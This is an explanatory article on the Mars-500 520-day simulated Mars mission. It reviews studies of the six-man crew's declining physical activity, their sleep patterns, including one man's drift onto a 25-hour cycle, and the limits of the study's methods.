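# Mars-500: How Six Men's Behaviour and Cognition Changed in 520 Days of Confinement

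## The 520-day simulation and how the crew was studied

Between 2007 and 2011, the Mars-500 project of the Institute of Biomedical Problems (IBMP) in Moscow confined three crews of volunteers in a mock spacecraft for 14, 105 and finally 520 days. The last study followed the timetable of a return flight to Mars. Six men went in on 3 June 2010 and came out on 4 November 2011, and researchers recorded their movement, sleep, concentration, feelings and quarrels throughout. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the Chinese space programme were partners in the project and together supplied three of the six men.

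Nobody had lived in a spacecraft, real or simulated, for as long as a Mars flight would take. Crews on the International Space Station usually stayed about six months, and the longest continuous stay in space, by the cosmonaut Valery Polyakov on the Mir station, lasted 437 days. A Mars flight with conventional engines would take about 520 days, with 250 days out, 30 at the planet and 240 back. Researchers can study weightlessness and radiation in orbit, but according to ESA's *Mars500*, an overview of the project, a simulation on the ground is inexpensive and better for studying long isolation. The agency wanted data that would help it choose crews and counter the harm isolation might do them.

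The fullest record of the men's behaviour comes from an American team led by Mathias Basner and David Dinges, sleep researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. The team's 2013 paper, *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis*, covered movement, sleep and reaction times. Its 2014 paper, *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars*, added mood, stress and conflict.

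Such studies also interest people who think about secluded deliberation, in which a small group, perhaps of human minds emulated on computers, would withdraw from the world to work through hard questions on everyone's behalf. Nobody has tried this, but the long confinement of capable, carefully chosen volunteers is among the closest situations researchers have studied.

### Pilots and timetable

The two shorter studies prepared for the 520-day one. The first, which lasted 14 days in November 2007, tested the facility and the operating procedures, according to ESA's *Mars500 quick facts*. In the second, four Russians and two Europeans spent 105 days inside, from 31 March to 14 July 2009. In *An experiment with a 105-day isolation*, Morukov, Demin and Vasil'eva (2012) used that study to make recommendations on method and organisation for the long one. The American team also used it to work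 out how best to collect its data.

For the 520 days, the organisers based the simulated flight on orbital mechanics. The main dates, as Basner and colleagues and ESA give them, were these:

| Mission day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 June 2010 | Hatch closes, simulated lift-off |
| 21 | 23 June 2010 | Simulated departure towards Mars |
| 54 | 26 July 2010 | Communication delay begins |
| 244 | 1 February 2011 | Arrival in orbit around Mars |
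| 255 | 12 February 2011 | Three men "land" |
| 257, 261, 265 | 14, 18 and 22 February 2011 | Walks on the mock surface |
| 270 | 27 February 2011 | The two halves of the crew reunite |
| 273 | 2 March 2011 | Simulated departure from Mars |
| 470 | 15 September 2011 | Communication delay ends |
| 520 | 4 November 2011 | Simulated return to Earth, end of the study |

For the landing, three of the six men moved into a small lander and spent fifteen days apart from the others. In an April exercise, the crew spent a week setting its own daily schedule and making its own decisions about the experiments, according to IBMP's archived project site, *Mars-500*.

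Basner and Dinges's team divided the mission into four 130-day quarters for most of their statistical analyses. The second quarter ended on day 260, in the middle of the landing, after one surface walk and before the other two. Any effect of the landing is therefore split between two quarters, so comparing quarters is not a sensitive way to detect it.

### Inside the modules

The habitat consisted of four hermetically sealed modules with a total volume of 550 cubic metres, or about 92 per man including storage. ESA's *The isolation facility* describes the layout. The living module measured 3.6 by 20 metres and held six private bedrooms, a kitchen and dining room, a living room, the main control room and a toilet. Each bedroom had about three square metres of floor, enough for a bed, a desk, a chair and some shelves. A smaller medical module had two berths where the crew could isolate and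 treat a sick man. The storage module, 24 metres long, contained the food, an experimental greenhouse, a bathroom, a sauna and a gym. The crew used the lander, which had three bunk beds, only during the thirty days at Mars. The mock Martian surface was outside the sealed volume, in a separate chamber of 1,200 cubic metres. Video cameras covered the common areas, so the men had privacy only in their bedrooms and where they washed.

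Once the hatch closed, only electricity, water and some air came in from outside, according to SpaceRef's *Hatch closed! 18-month Mars500 mission has begun*. All the food was on board from the first day. The fresh food ran out after a few weeks, according to ESA's *Mars500 menu* (2012), and the men then ate from packets. They had to make the food last while following the strictly controlled diets that some experiments required. They could shower about once a week.

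Operations ran on ordinary 24-hour clock time. On a typical workday the men washed and had breakfast from 8:00, met at 9:30, then inspected the facility, prepared experiments and did operational work until lunch at 13:30. They did experiments and physical training from 14:30 to 19:30, then had supper and free time. Sleep was scheduled from 23:30 to 8:00. The men worked five days and then had two off, except when the organisers staged an illness, equipment failure or other emergency. ESA also mentions a rota of night shifts, so not every man will have followed this timetable every night.

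### Six men, three agencies

Russia chose three of the men, ESA two and the China National Space Administration one. They were between 27 and 38 years old when the simulation began, with an average age of 32. Their backgrounds were in engineering, medicine and the military, much like those of International Space Station crews.

More than 5,600 people applied in an early round of the European selection, and 32 of them reached the European Astronaut Centre in Cologne, according to ESA's *Mars500* (2008). They had a medical examination, a psychological test that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) also used to select pilots, and an interview with a panel that wanted emotionally stable team workers who were open to other cultures and could tolerate spartan living. Candidates for the final crew needed English and Russian, as well as work experience in medicine, biology or engineering, according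 to ESA's *To the limit of human endurance*. *The effect of long-term confinement and the efficacy of exercise countermeasures*, a study of the crew's strength, reports that the six men took the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a widely used personality questionnaire, to screen them for social compatibility and motivation.

Each agency screened its own candidates, and Basner and colleagues could not establish how comparable the procedures were. All six men had passed some test of resilience, though perhaps not an equally demanding one, and would probably cope better than six men picked at random. The screening either missed the differences that still appeared among them or was not designed to remove those differences.

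The crew trained together from February 2010, a little over three months before the start. IBMP had reason to want this after its 1999–2000 isolation experiment, in which crews who had not trained together shared the facility and one participant left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's celebration. Boris Morukov, the former cosmonaut who directed Mars-500, had that kind of experience in mind when he told reporters that each man had "the right to end the experiment and walk out" (The Moscow Times, *520-Day Mars Flight Simulation Begins*).

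All six men stayed to the end. Each received three million roubles, about $100,000, according to AFP's *Moscow 'Mars mission' ends after 520 days* (2011), and the press followed the mission closely. With that much money and public attention at stake, their staying is rather weak evidence that they bore the confinement well.

### The letters a to f

The men's names, ages and jobs were public from the start, and the results include depression scores, sleeping problems and reports of conflict, which nobody would want published under his own name. Basner and colleagues therefore gave each man a random letter from a to f and reported nothing by nationality, age, profession or role. Other researchers kept the same letters. *Wireless Monitoring of Changes in Crew Relations during Long-Duration Mission Simulation*, a study of contact within the crew, uses them so that readers can compare one man's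 sleep, mood and social contacts across papers. However, anyone who worked out which man a letter stood for would learn all of these things about him.

It would be wrong to try to work out which man each letter stands for. The men answered intimate questions every week for researchers who kept their identities out of the results, and a wrong guess would attribute one man's depression score to another. A correct guess would teach us nothing, because a crew of three Russians, two western Europeans and one Chinese man is too small to support conclusions about nationality, age or job.

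### What the instruments recorded

Throughout the mission, each man wore a watch-sized device on his non-dominant wrist to record his movement, a method called actigraphy. The device took 32 readings a second, kept the largest change in acceleration within each second, and summed these into an activity count for each minute. It also measured the light that reached the wrist. Software classified each minute as active wakefulness, waking rest or sleep, and the researchers corrected obvious mistakes by hand in less than 3 per cent of cases. This gave 4.396 million minutes of valid data, 98 per cent of the possible total.

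The method infers sleep from stillness, which introduces a known error. Basner and colleagues tested the software on 22 healthy adults in a closed laboratory, comparing its results with direct observation by day and with polysomnography, a recording of sleep through electrodes on the body, by night. Over the full 24 hours, the software correctly classified 97.0 per cent of sleep and 96.2 per cent of wakefulness. During time in bed, however, it detected only 46.4 per cent of wakefulness, mostly because people who lie awake without moving produce the same signal as sleepers, and it overstated sleep by an average of 26 minutes a night. The researchers saw no reason why this error should change as the mission went on. If they are right, it inflates the absolute hours of sleep but leaves the trends more or less intact. That seems a fair assumption for the crew as a whole, but it is less safe for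 a man with insomnia, who may lie still and awake for much longer than healthy volunteers do.

The PVT-B, a brief version of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, measures sustained attention in three minutes. The subject watches a red box on a laptop screen and presses the space bar as soon as a yellow counter appears, which happens at random intervals of two to five seconds. A response of 355 milliseconds or more counts as a lapse, and one under 130 milliseconds counts as a false start. Each man took the test twice on one day of every week, after waking and in the evening, while a camera filmed his face for slow eyelid closures, a sign of sleepiness. The six men completed all 888 tests over 74 weeks. People hardly improve at the PVT-B with practice, so researchers can repeat it for seventeen months and still attribute changes in the scores to changes in alertness. The test measures only alertness,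 and the American team gave no test of reasoning, memory or judgement.

The men filled in questionnaires on the same days, in Russian for the three Russians and in English for the others. The Beck Depression Inventory covers symptoms such as guilt, tiredness and loss of pleasure over the past week. The team left out its question about suicidal thoughts out of cultural sensitivity, leaving 20 items. In the Profile of Mood States, the men rated how well each of 37 adjectives described them at that moment. They also marked their stress, exhaustion, tiredness, workload and sleep quality on 100-millimetre lines between two opposites. In a short conflict questionnaire, they reported whether they had been in conflict with a crewmate or with mission control during the past week, and whether they had resolved it, but were not asked for names. The whole battery took about ten minutes, morning and evening,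 according to *520-day Mars simulation* (2010), a release by the American funder, the National Space Biomedical Research Institute.

The men completed every one of these forms, but they may not have answered candidly. Before the hatch closed, the team had each man fill in a social desirability bias scale to gauge how far he tended to describe himself too favourably. In an interview on the second day after the mission, the team also asked each man which two crewmates he had communicated with most.

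### One protocol among 91

Basner and Dinges's protocol was one of 91 experiments on the same crew. There were 34 in biochemistry, immunology and biology, 21 in psychology, 20 in physiology, 8 in microbiology and 8 in operations and technology. Most were Russian. Many only involved taking samples, about once a month, but several were interventions. ESA's *Scientific protocols* lists exercise combined with amino-acid supplements, which the researchers thought might affect mood, a probiotic food for some of the crew, and blue-enriched light to influence alertness and sleep. The extra blue light was used from day 439 to day 499, in the fourth quarter of the mission. DLR's *German Mars 500 experiments* adds vibration training for physical fitness. The American team had no control over these interventions, which may have caused some of the effects it measured.

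The study had no control group of men who kept the same timetable but went home at night, so researchers cannot cleanly separate the effect of confinement from the effects of dim light, dull work, packaged food or the passage of seventeen months. A sample of six is also very small for any statistical purpose.

The simulation did not reproduce the weightlessness, radiation or threat to life of real spaceflight. A true Mars crew would probably fare worse physically, but it is less clear whether they would fare worse psychologically. Psychologists cited by The Moscow Times thought that a mock mission could be harder in some ways, because the crew experiences the routine of a real mission without its euphoria or danger.

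The absence of women caused some argument. AFP attributed it to a wish to avoid sexual tension. In the 1999–2000 experiment, a Canadian woman had complained that a Russian team captain forcibly kissed her. Morukov said that the organisers had considered female candidates and had not aimed for an all-male crew. Because only men took part, the results give no basis for conclusions about mixed or all-female crews.

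The American team also had only limited access to the men before and after the 520 days. By contrast, *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement* describes four weeks of baseline measurements before the hatch closed and two weeks of tests after it opened. Basner and colleagues had some sleep data from before the mission, but they could not establish the men's psychological state before or after it. The changes they report in mood and test scores are therefore relative to earlier months of confinement. A shift in the first days inside would not show up, and the first quarter was itself unusual because the men rated their workload higher then than at any later time.

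## The decline in physical activity

The six men moved less and less as the mission went on. Basner and colleagues called this hypokinesis, meaning abnormally little movement. Wrist recordings showed that the men spent less of each day in active wakefulness and moved less vigorously while they were active.

Active wakefulness fell by 1.12 hours a day per man, or 7.0 per cent, between the first and last quarters of the mission. Sleep rose by 0.59 hours a day and waking rest, when a man is awake but hardly moving, by 0.54 hours. Apart from rounding, these increases account for the loss.

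| Hours per day | First quarter | Last quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active wakefulness | about 15.8 | about 14.7 | −1.12 (−7.0%) |
| Sleep | 7.12 | 7.71 | +0.59 (+8.4%) |
| Waking rest | about 1.1 | about 1.6 | +0.54 (+50.4%) |

The paper gives the hours of sleep. Waking rest rose by 50.4 per cent, but this was only about half an hour (0.54 hours) a day, which implies a starting level of about 1.07 hours. Active wakefulness is the rest of the 24 hours.

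The same changes appeared on working days and days off, and when the team analysed day and night separately. About half of the software's small error came from confusing sleep with waking rest, so the one-hour drop in activity is more certain than how that hour was split between sleep and rest.

The extra sleep was spread very unevenly across the crew. Crewmember e slept 1.28 hours a day longer in the last quarter of the mission than in the first, a slept 1.04 hours longer and b 0.94 hours longer. Crewmember d gained 0.38 hours and c 0.24, while f, who had trouble falling asleep, slept 0.32 hours less. Crewmembers c, d and f averaged a gain of only six minutes a day each, so nearly all of the crew's increase came from a, b and e. The crew slept 673 hours more in the second half of the mission than in the first, or about 26 minutes per man per day.

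### When the men slowed down

Active wakefulness dropped sharply in the first three months, then declined slowly for about thirteen more. In the last 20 days it rose sharply, and sleep and rest fell. The intensity of movement followed a similar pattern. The team drew the trend as a smooth curve that can turn at most three times, so the timing of these changes is approximate. The team also compared the last 20 days directly with each of the two 60-day periods before them and found clear differences (P < 0.002), so the evidence for the final rise does not depend on the curve. Because the last quarter includes those 20 more active days, its average somewhat understates how far activity had fallen before the final rise.

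Sleep rose slightly less steadily than activity fell. The men averaged less than 6.78 hours in the first 40 days, the least of any 40-day period, so part of the later increase may have been recovery from a busy start. Sleep then dipped from 7.33 to 7.13 hours in the 80 days up to and including the Mars landing, when the men rated themselves more tired.

### A second device, worn at the waist

In *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement*, Daniel Belavý and colleagues measured the men's activity with an accelerometer on the belt, which reflects whole-body movement more directly than a wrist sensor does. The men wore it for six days at a time on thirteen occasions, beginning on the fourth day of isolation. The team calculated how far and how fast each man walked, along with what it called activity temperature, the average acceleration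 of the body's centre of mass after subtracting gravity. This rises when a man stands up, sits down or changes pace.

Activity temperature fell progressively (p < 0.00001). Distance walked, about 3.7 kilometres a day at the start, fell only marginally, and the drop was statistically significant at only one session, around day 180. Walking speed stayed the same or rose slightly. The men apparently covered nearly as much ground as before but changed position or pace less. With only six men, the study could easily have missed a moderate fall in distance (p = 0.07), so the result does not rule out a decline in walking. Two teams using different devices on different parts of the body found the same general trend in the same men, so a fault in the wrist sensors is unlikely to explain the decline in activity.

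The men's legs also lost some power. Standing on a force plate, they squatted briefly and jumped as high as they could, then hopped ten times on one leg. Jump power and hopping force both fell during the mission (p < 0.001), even after the team adjusted for weight loss, though jump height hardly changed. Grip force did not change significantly. Bed-rest studies show the same contrast between legs and arms, and one would expect it in men who move less.

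Separate strength tests only partly match the hopping results. Christopher Gaffney and colleagues, in *The effect of long-term confinement and the efficacy of exercise countermeasures*, found that the men lost force in the leg press but not in the calf muscles, which hopping mainly relies on. The results might differ because the calf test measured a push without movement, whereas hopping is explosive.

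The men may have jumped and hopped less well because they were making less effort. To check this, Belavý and colleagues had them rate themselves on eight adjectives and combined the answers into a motivation score, which rose slightly but not significantly (p = 0.20). The score is a rough guide to whether a man feels like moving, because only two of the adjectives, "energetic" and "powerful", concern physical effort, while others include "popular" and "communicative". Grip force is better evidence, since a man who no longer made an effort would also have squeezed less hard. However, jumping and hopping improved again three days after the hatch opened, and so did the motivation score. Three days is too short for muscle to regrow, so reduced effort may have played some part in the decline.

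### Possible explanations

A lighter workload is the simplest explanation for the steep initial fall in activity. It probably explains much of the change in the first three months but rather little in the following thirteen. According to Basner and colleagues, the men rated their workload at 43.2 out of 100 in the first quarter, then 33.4, 30.3 and 32.0. The ratings did not change significantly after the first quarter, yet sleep kept increasing until the last. Activity on days off also declined, although the men had little work on those days, and they became more active in the final 20 days without any extra work.

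Monotony fits the slow decline better, because a routine can become duller even when the amount of work stays the same. Basner and colleagues thought that the crew needed ways of coping with boredom after the first quarter, when work was light and the communication delay had become pronounced. The belt sensor also recorded a sudden increase in walking speed and distance around day 280, just after the simulated departure from Mars. The break in routine could have caused this, although a block of running exercise was due to start on day 285 and may have contributed. However, monotony would fit almost any steady decline. The American team did not ask the men how bored they were, so we cannot check whether the most bored slowed down most.

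The habitat was dim, and the light at the men's wrists during active wakefulness fell by 25.6 per cent, from an average of 104.8 lux in the first quarter to 78.0 in the last. Dim light might have made the men sluggish, but they controlled the lighting themselves, so they might equally have turned it down or kept to darker corners because they were already sluggish. The European experiment with blue-enriched light offers a partial test. Basner and colleagues compared its 60 days with the 60 days before it and found no significant difference in sleep or waking. This is only moderate evidence against light as the main cause, because the team did not know how closely the men had followed the lighting schedule.

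The effect of exercise is harder to judge, because the men did not always complete the training the researchers asked for, and Belavý and colleagues never received detailed records of what training they did. Skipping more and more sessions would have reduced the men's activity, but even giving up training altogether would have accounted for less than half of the decline. Yuan, Custaud and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, put the training programme at about 30 minutes a day, whereas active wakefulness fell by 67 minutes a day. The men also walked farther and faster in the periods when the programme included running, so they must have done at least some of the training.

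Basner and colleagues suggested that the crew's behaviour resembled torpor, a term biologists use for the lowered metabolism and body temperature of some mammals and birds. They were thinking of animals that sleep more in captivity or in winter, and called it "behavioral torpor" because they had measured only behaviour. The description is fair, but it does not explain why the men slowed down.

The questionnaires are evidence against torpor, if torpor means feeling lethargic. The men's average vigour score fell from 49.8 to 44.5 in the second quarter, but recovered to 48.6 and 50.5 in the third and fourth quarters while they were becoming less active. Their ratings of physical exhaustion fell from 23.4 in the first quarter to 18.0 in the last, and their reactions became faster in the second half of the mission. They were also sleeping longer, so they may simply have been well rested. Their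 metabolism may still have slowed. Yuan and colleagues cite measurements in which the crew's average daytime heart rate fell from about 77 to 66 beats a minute, but sitting still more often would also lower heart rate.

Mission managers attributed the burst of activity at the end of the mission to personal activities in anticipation of the hatch opening. Several other possible explanations do not fit the evidence. Neither the scheduled workload nor the men's ratings of it rose. The running exercise planned for the end of the mission had begun on day 451, and the communication delay had ended on day 470, both well before activity increased. The blue light was turned off on day 499, at about the time of the increase, but the men had been just as inactive in the 60 days before it was turned on.

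Anticipation of going home is therefore the best available explanation for the increase in activity over the last 20 days. It also suggests that the men had been physically able to move more all along. However, this explanation comes from the managers, and nobody recorded what the men were doing. If they were packing and clearing up, that work may explain the increase, regardless of how they felt about going home.

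### What a control group would have shown

Mars-500 had no control group of six similar men who did the same work and exercise for 520 days but went home every night. If such a group had also become less active after three months, the cause would probably be the work or the study losing its novelty; if it had stayed active, confinement would be the likelier cause. Gaffney and colleagues wanted a group that did no exercise, which would have shown how much strength the training preserved but not why the crew became less active. Such groups are rare because most space simulations make exercise mandatory (Abeln, Fomina and colleagues, 2022, *Chronic, acute and protocol-dependent effects of exercise on psycho-physiological health*).

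Mars-500 did not compare the crew's activity during confinement with their activity before or after it, and other isolation studies give only limited evidence of what that comparison would have shown. *Effects of isolation, crowding, and different psychological countermeasures on crew behavior* found that volunteers in a chamber of 50 cubic metres, one eleventh of the Mars-500 volume, moved 30 per cent less than during the preparatory stage and 29 per cent less than during recovery. If moving into the Mars-500 habitat had a similar but smaller effect, the men were already less active than usual in the first quarter, and the 7 per cent decline measures only the further drop after that.

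People in isolation do not have to become inactive. *Ultrasound assessments of organs and blood vessels* describes a group that spent 40 days in a cave in 2021. They had to walk the 800 metres between their sleeping area and living space at least twice a day, and they went on trips lasting several hours to explore and fetch water. They were more active than people in any other confinement study, and their fitness hardly suffered. The Mars-500 crew lived in a module 20 metres long with all their food on board, so they had few such reasons to move. Lack of space can explain why the men were inactive, but it cannot by itself explain why their activity declined, since the size of the module stayed the same.

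The four people in the Chinese study by Yuan and colleagues had a much larger habitat than the Mars-500 crew and did plenty of physical work, tending greenhouses that supplied most of their food. Exercise was voluntary, and the average per person fell from 191 minutes in the first month to 72 in the sixth. The researchers thought workload and a lack of motivation kept the crew from following their exercise advice. They also counted the crew's movements, gestures and facial expressions during monthly medical tests, and the rate fell by about half between the first month and the second. Familiarity with the tests may explain some of that drop. Still, this crew slowed down early despite having more space and physical work, which makes it harder to attribute the whole decline in Mars-500 to light work.

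People at several Antarctic stations also slept longer and did less voluntary physical activity in winter, according to *Exercise and physiological monitoring in isolated, confined and extreme environments* (Lima, Dinis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 17 studies. This is consistent with an effect of darkness, but the Antarctic winter also brings cold and confinement, and the studies were small and used different methods.

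### The man who stayed active

Crewmember d was 1.85 times as active while awake as the rest of the crew, measured by wrist movement. If the other five men were equally active, he accounted for about 27 per cent of the crew's waking movement. He also slept an average of 7.79 hours a day, the second most in the crew, and spent very little time in waking rest.

Crew member d lived in the same dim modules and on the same timetable as the others, and he rated his workload the lowest of the six, at 18.5 against a crew average of 34.8. The habitat therefore did not force every man to be inactive, and a man could keep moving without feeling busy. His activity figure of 1.85 is an average for the whole mission, so it does not show whether he slowed down along with the others. No one established how active he was in ordinary life, so he may always have moved that much.

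## Sleep that fell out of step

All six men were scheduled to sleep from 23:30 to 8:00. Crewmembers c, d, e and f slept once a night on a 24-hour rhythm, as planned, although f found it harder and harder to fall asleep. Crewmember a split his sleep between night and day. Crewmember b's days stretched to almost 25 hours, so his sleep shifted steadily later, moving around the clock.

### Light and the body clock

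People have an internal clock that makes them sleepy at some hours and alert at others. Its period averages 24.18 hours, according to the research Basner and colleagues cite. Without correction, an average person would fall asleep about 11 minutes later every day and be almost four days behind after 520 days. Outside cues normally prevent this by resetting the clock a little each day, a process called entrainment. Light is the most important cue, though meals and exercise also help.

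Light shifts the body clock earlier or later depending on when it reaches the eyes. Body temperature is lowest late in the night, usually a few hours before waking. Light before that point delays the clock, and light after it shifts the clock earlier. Someone who gets bright light in the morning and darkness at night therefore stays on a 24-hour day, while someone who sits under a lamp at two in the morning tends to fall asleep and wake later. Blue light, at wavelengths of about 446 to 477 nanometres, has the strongest effect.

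The habitat's fluorescent lamps gave off little light in that range. The men's wrist sensors recorded less than 177 lux for 90 per cent of their waking time, and reached 981 lux for only 0.05 per cent of that time, or about half a minute a day. *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)*, a 2020 review by Zivi, De Gennaro and Ferlazzo, gives 300 to 500 lux for an indoor workplace and about 100,000 for direct sunlight. A sleeve can cover a wrist sensor, so the men's eyes may have received somewhat more light than the sensors recorded, but nothing close to daylight.

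The men also controlled the lamps, so a man who could not sleep could keep his light on during the hours when light delays the body clock. Submarine crews have less freedom. *Sleeping under the Ocean* measured the sleep of men on a French nuclear submarine, who also had no daylight, and found no significant change between day 21 of the patrol (406 minutes a night) and day 51 (393 minutes). According to Zivi and colleagues, the researchers attributed this stability to the imposed schedule and the control of light and temperature on board. The study had no measurements from before the patrol, so the men's sleep could already have changed by day 21.

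Because the light in Mars-500 was weak, it did less to correct the men's body clocks each day, so differences between the men could affect their sleep rhythms. The light alone cannot explain what happened, because five of the six kept a 24-hour rhythm under the same lamps.

### Crewmember b's 25-hour day

Crewmember b's sleep-wake cycle averaged 24.98 hours over the mission, so he fell another 0.98 hours behind the clock with each cycle. At that rate, he needed about 24.5 cycles, or 25 days, to come back into step with the others. Over the 520 days (12,480 hours) of the mission, he went through about 500 sleep-wake cycles, 20 fewer than the number of calendar days.

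About every 25 days, b's night fell in the middle of his crewmates' day. Scientific American's *What a fake Mars mission says about our own sleep habits* gives the interval as two weeks, but that is roughly how long he took to go from being in step with them to being opposite.

His sleep drifted more slowly at first. His cycle lengthened from 24.72 to 25.06 hours over the mission, so the time his sleep took to move all the way around the clock fell from about 34 days to 24. He fell asleep at 2:30 on average in the first week and at 5:12 by the fourth, a delay of about eight minutes a day. An average internal clock would drift by about eleven minutes a day if nothing corrected it. The later drift of about an hour a day needs a further explanation, because healthy adults' internal clocks do not run that slow.

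Basner and colleagues thought late-night light was probably part of the cause. Crewmember b was awake later than the others, and readings from his wrist showed light at hours when it would delay his body clock. That delay would then keep him up later the next night, again with the lights on. Volunteers in older isolation experiments, who also had room light late in their day, had similar cycles of around 25 hours. The explanation is plausible, but the light readings cannot confirm it, because a man whose clock is drifting for some other reason will also be up at night with the lights on.

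The team could not tell how long each cycle of b's internal clock lasted, because it had no hormone measurements and saw only when he slept. It therefore called him "behaviorally" free-running, meaning that his pattern of sleep and waking no longer followed the 24-hour day. He still came to breakfast between 8:00 and 10:00 every morning, but neither the meal nor the company was enough to keep his sleep on a 24-hour schedule.

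He may have been prone to this before the mission. On the two nights the team recorded beforehand, he fell asleep at 0:51 and 2:01, and he napped on both days. Afterwards he told the interviewers that he often went to bed very late, especially on holidays, and sometimes slept in the daytime to make up for it. He did not consider this unusual, and the medical screening was supposed to have excluded sleep disorders. Basner and colleagues concluded that he was probably an evening type whose tendency to drift became much worse in the habitat's light. Two nights are weak evidence for that, but the interview supports it.

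The team also noted that only crewmembers a and b fell asleep about two hours or more later in the first month than before the mission. It reported delays of 1 hour 59 minutes for a and 3 hours 22 minutes for b, but the bedtimes in its table give a delay of only 2 hours 20 minutes for b. In the same table, crewmember e fell asleep about an hour and a half later, yet e kept a 24-hour rhythm throughout. Falling asleep later in the first weeks was therefore not a reliable warning of what happened to b.

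### How the team measured the rhythm

To find each man's rhythm, Basner and colleagues turned his wrist recordings into a long string of ones and zeros, with a one for each minute of sleep and a zero for each minute awake, including waking rest. They then measured how strongly the string repeated at different frequencies, using the Fourier transform:

P(f) = |Σ xₙ e^(−2πifn)|²

Here xₙ is the one or zero for minute n, and f is the frequency in cycles per minute. P is large when sleep keeps returning at the same point of a cycle, because the terms add up, and small when sleep falls at all points of the cycle, because they largely cancel. The frequency with the highest P gives the man's dominant period.

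The team did this for 90 days at a time, moving forward 10 days with each step, to see whether the rhythm changed. A 90-day stretch has limited resolution. It holds 87 cycles of 24.83 hours or 86 cycles of 25.12 hours, and b's average lies between the two. The team therefore fitted a curve through the highest point and its two neighbours and took the top of the curve as the period. This works well for a steady rhythm, but it makes any change hard to date precisely because each estimate uses three months of sleep.

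Five men had one dominant peak at 24 hours. Crewmember b had a large peak near 25 hours and a smaller one at 24. The team attributed the smaller peak to his breakfasts.

### Crewmembers a and f

Crewmember a slept for a long time at night and napped during the day. He slept 50.8 per cent more in the daytime in the second half of the mission, but his rhythm stayed at 24 hours because his main sleep always came at night. Basner and colleagues suspected that his clock, too, was poorly entrained, but he may simply have liked to nap and had the time. He slept more than anyone else, and his ratings of his sleep improved from 20.5 in the first quarter to 0.6 in the last, on a scale where 0 is good and 100 is poor.

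Crewmember f slept the least in the crew, averaging 6.54 hours a day, although the timetable allowed him 8.5 hours a night. His average fell from 6.80 hours in the first quarter to 6.33 in the third, then rose slightly to 6.48. He was the only man who slept less as the mission went on, which Basner and colleagues attributed to worsening trouble falling asleep. He also made far more errors than the others on the attention test, as one would expect after months of short sleep.

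| Crewmember | Sleep pattern | Hours a day, from the wrist sensor | His own rating (0 good, 100 poor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Night sleep and a daytime nap | 7.94 | 9.2 |
| b | Cycle of about 25 hours | 7.55 | 12.3 |
| c | Once a night | 7.25 | 22.2 |
| d | Once a night | 7.79 | 5.4 |
| e | Once a night | 7.26 | 41.1 |
| f | Once a night, with trouble falling asleep | 6.54 | 47.3 |

The two men who slept at the most unusual hours were quite content with their sleep, while the two who complained most, e and f, slept at normal times. Crewmember e kept rating his sleep as rather poor even though he was sleeping over an hour longer by the end. Asking the men how they slept would therefore have identified f's problem but missed b's. Some of the men may have understated their problems in these self-reports.

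### A fifth of the mission out of step

To see how often the men's hours clashed, the team compared all six recordings minute by minute. It counted the minutes when one man was asleep while the other five were awake, or awake while the other five were asleep. It left out the 11.5 per cent of minutes in which any man's reading was missing, then scaled the results up to the full 520 days.

Crewmembers a and b were out of step in this way for a combined 2,498 hours, about a fifth of the mission. No minute was counted twice, because two men cannot both be the only one asleep. Crewmember b accounted for 1,959 of those hours, or nearly four a day. Crewmember a accounted for the other 539, about one a day, which is roughly what a regular nap would produce.

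The true mismatch was probably larger. If a napped while b was also asleep, that time counted for neither man, because neither was the only one sleeping. But a man on night shift while the others slept would add to his total without having any trouble with his body clock. Night shifts could explain some of a's hours but hardly most of b's.

A man who sleeps through the working day may be drowsy or absent when the crew needs him for a scheduled task. He also sees less of the others, which probably helps explain why their crewmates seldom named crewmen a or b as the men they talked to most.

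### How much the men really slept

The reported hours of sleep are all too high, by roughly 26.4 minutes a night (95 per cent confidence interval 18.0 to 34.8 minutes), based on a validation study by Basner and colleagues. Subtracting 26.4 minutes would lower the crew's average from 7.39 to 6.95 hours. The team published the uncorrected figures because the size of the correction was so uncertain.

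The error also grows with the time a person spends awake in bed. Judging by the validation study's accuracy figures, its healthy volunteers were awake for a little over an hour of their eight hours in bed, and the software counted more than half of that time as sleep. If a man lay awake for two hours instead, the software would overestimate his sleep by about 53 minutes at the same error rates. The standard correction puts crewmember f's sleep at about 6.1 hours a day, but he had difficulty falling asleep, so the real figure may well have been under six.

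A Russian team measured the men's sleep more directly, using electrodes (polysomnography), for *Effects of long-term isolation and anticipation of significant event on sleep* (Zavalko, Rasskazova and colleagues, 2013). The team recorded all six men ten weeks before the isolation, four times during it and two weeks after it. Each session covered two consecutive nights, and 63 of the recordings were usable, according to Zivi and colleagues.

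During the isolation the men took longer to fall asleep and spent a smaller share of their time in bed asleep. Once asleep, they reached deep sleep sooner. Zivi and colleagues write that they reached it later, but their table agrees with the original study. The difference from the nights before the mission was clearest in the last session, about six weeks before the hatch opened. Poor nights became more common shortly before the Mars landing and less common in the two weeks after it. Zavalko and colleagues concluded that waiting for an important event can disturb the sleep of healthy men in isolation, mainly by making it harder to fall asleep.

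The result for the landing is fairly convincing because sleep got worse beforehand and better afterwards, and the wrist sensors also showed a dip in sleep at that time. The result for the end of the mission is weaker because the team recorded the men six weeks before the end, around day 475, when they were living under unusual lighting in the middle of the blue-light experiment. Crewmember b complicates the results from every session because he contributed about a sixth of the nights, and how quickly he fell asleep would have depended on where his sleep schedule was in its 25-day shift around the clock.

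These recordings also raise the possibility that some of the extra sleep the wrist sensors showed was time awake in bed, since the sensors' error would have grown if the men lay awake longer towards the end. This probably doesn't explain the whole increase. At the error rates from the validation study, the men would have had to lie awake for more than an hour longer each night, and their average rating of their sleep did not get worse.

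### The blue-light experiment

From day 439 to day 499, the crew tested extra blue light as a possible remedy. According to ESA, the researchers, led by Luzian Wolf, expected it to improve the men's circadian rhythms, alertness and sleep, because the eye has a second light-sensing system, separate from the one that forms images, that responds most strongly to blue light and helps set the body clock. They planned to measure the hormone melatonin in the men's saliva, which would have provided the record of the internal clock that Basner and Dinges's team lacked.

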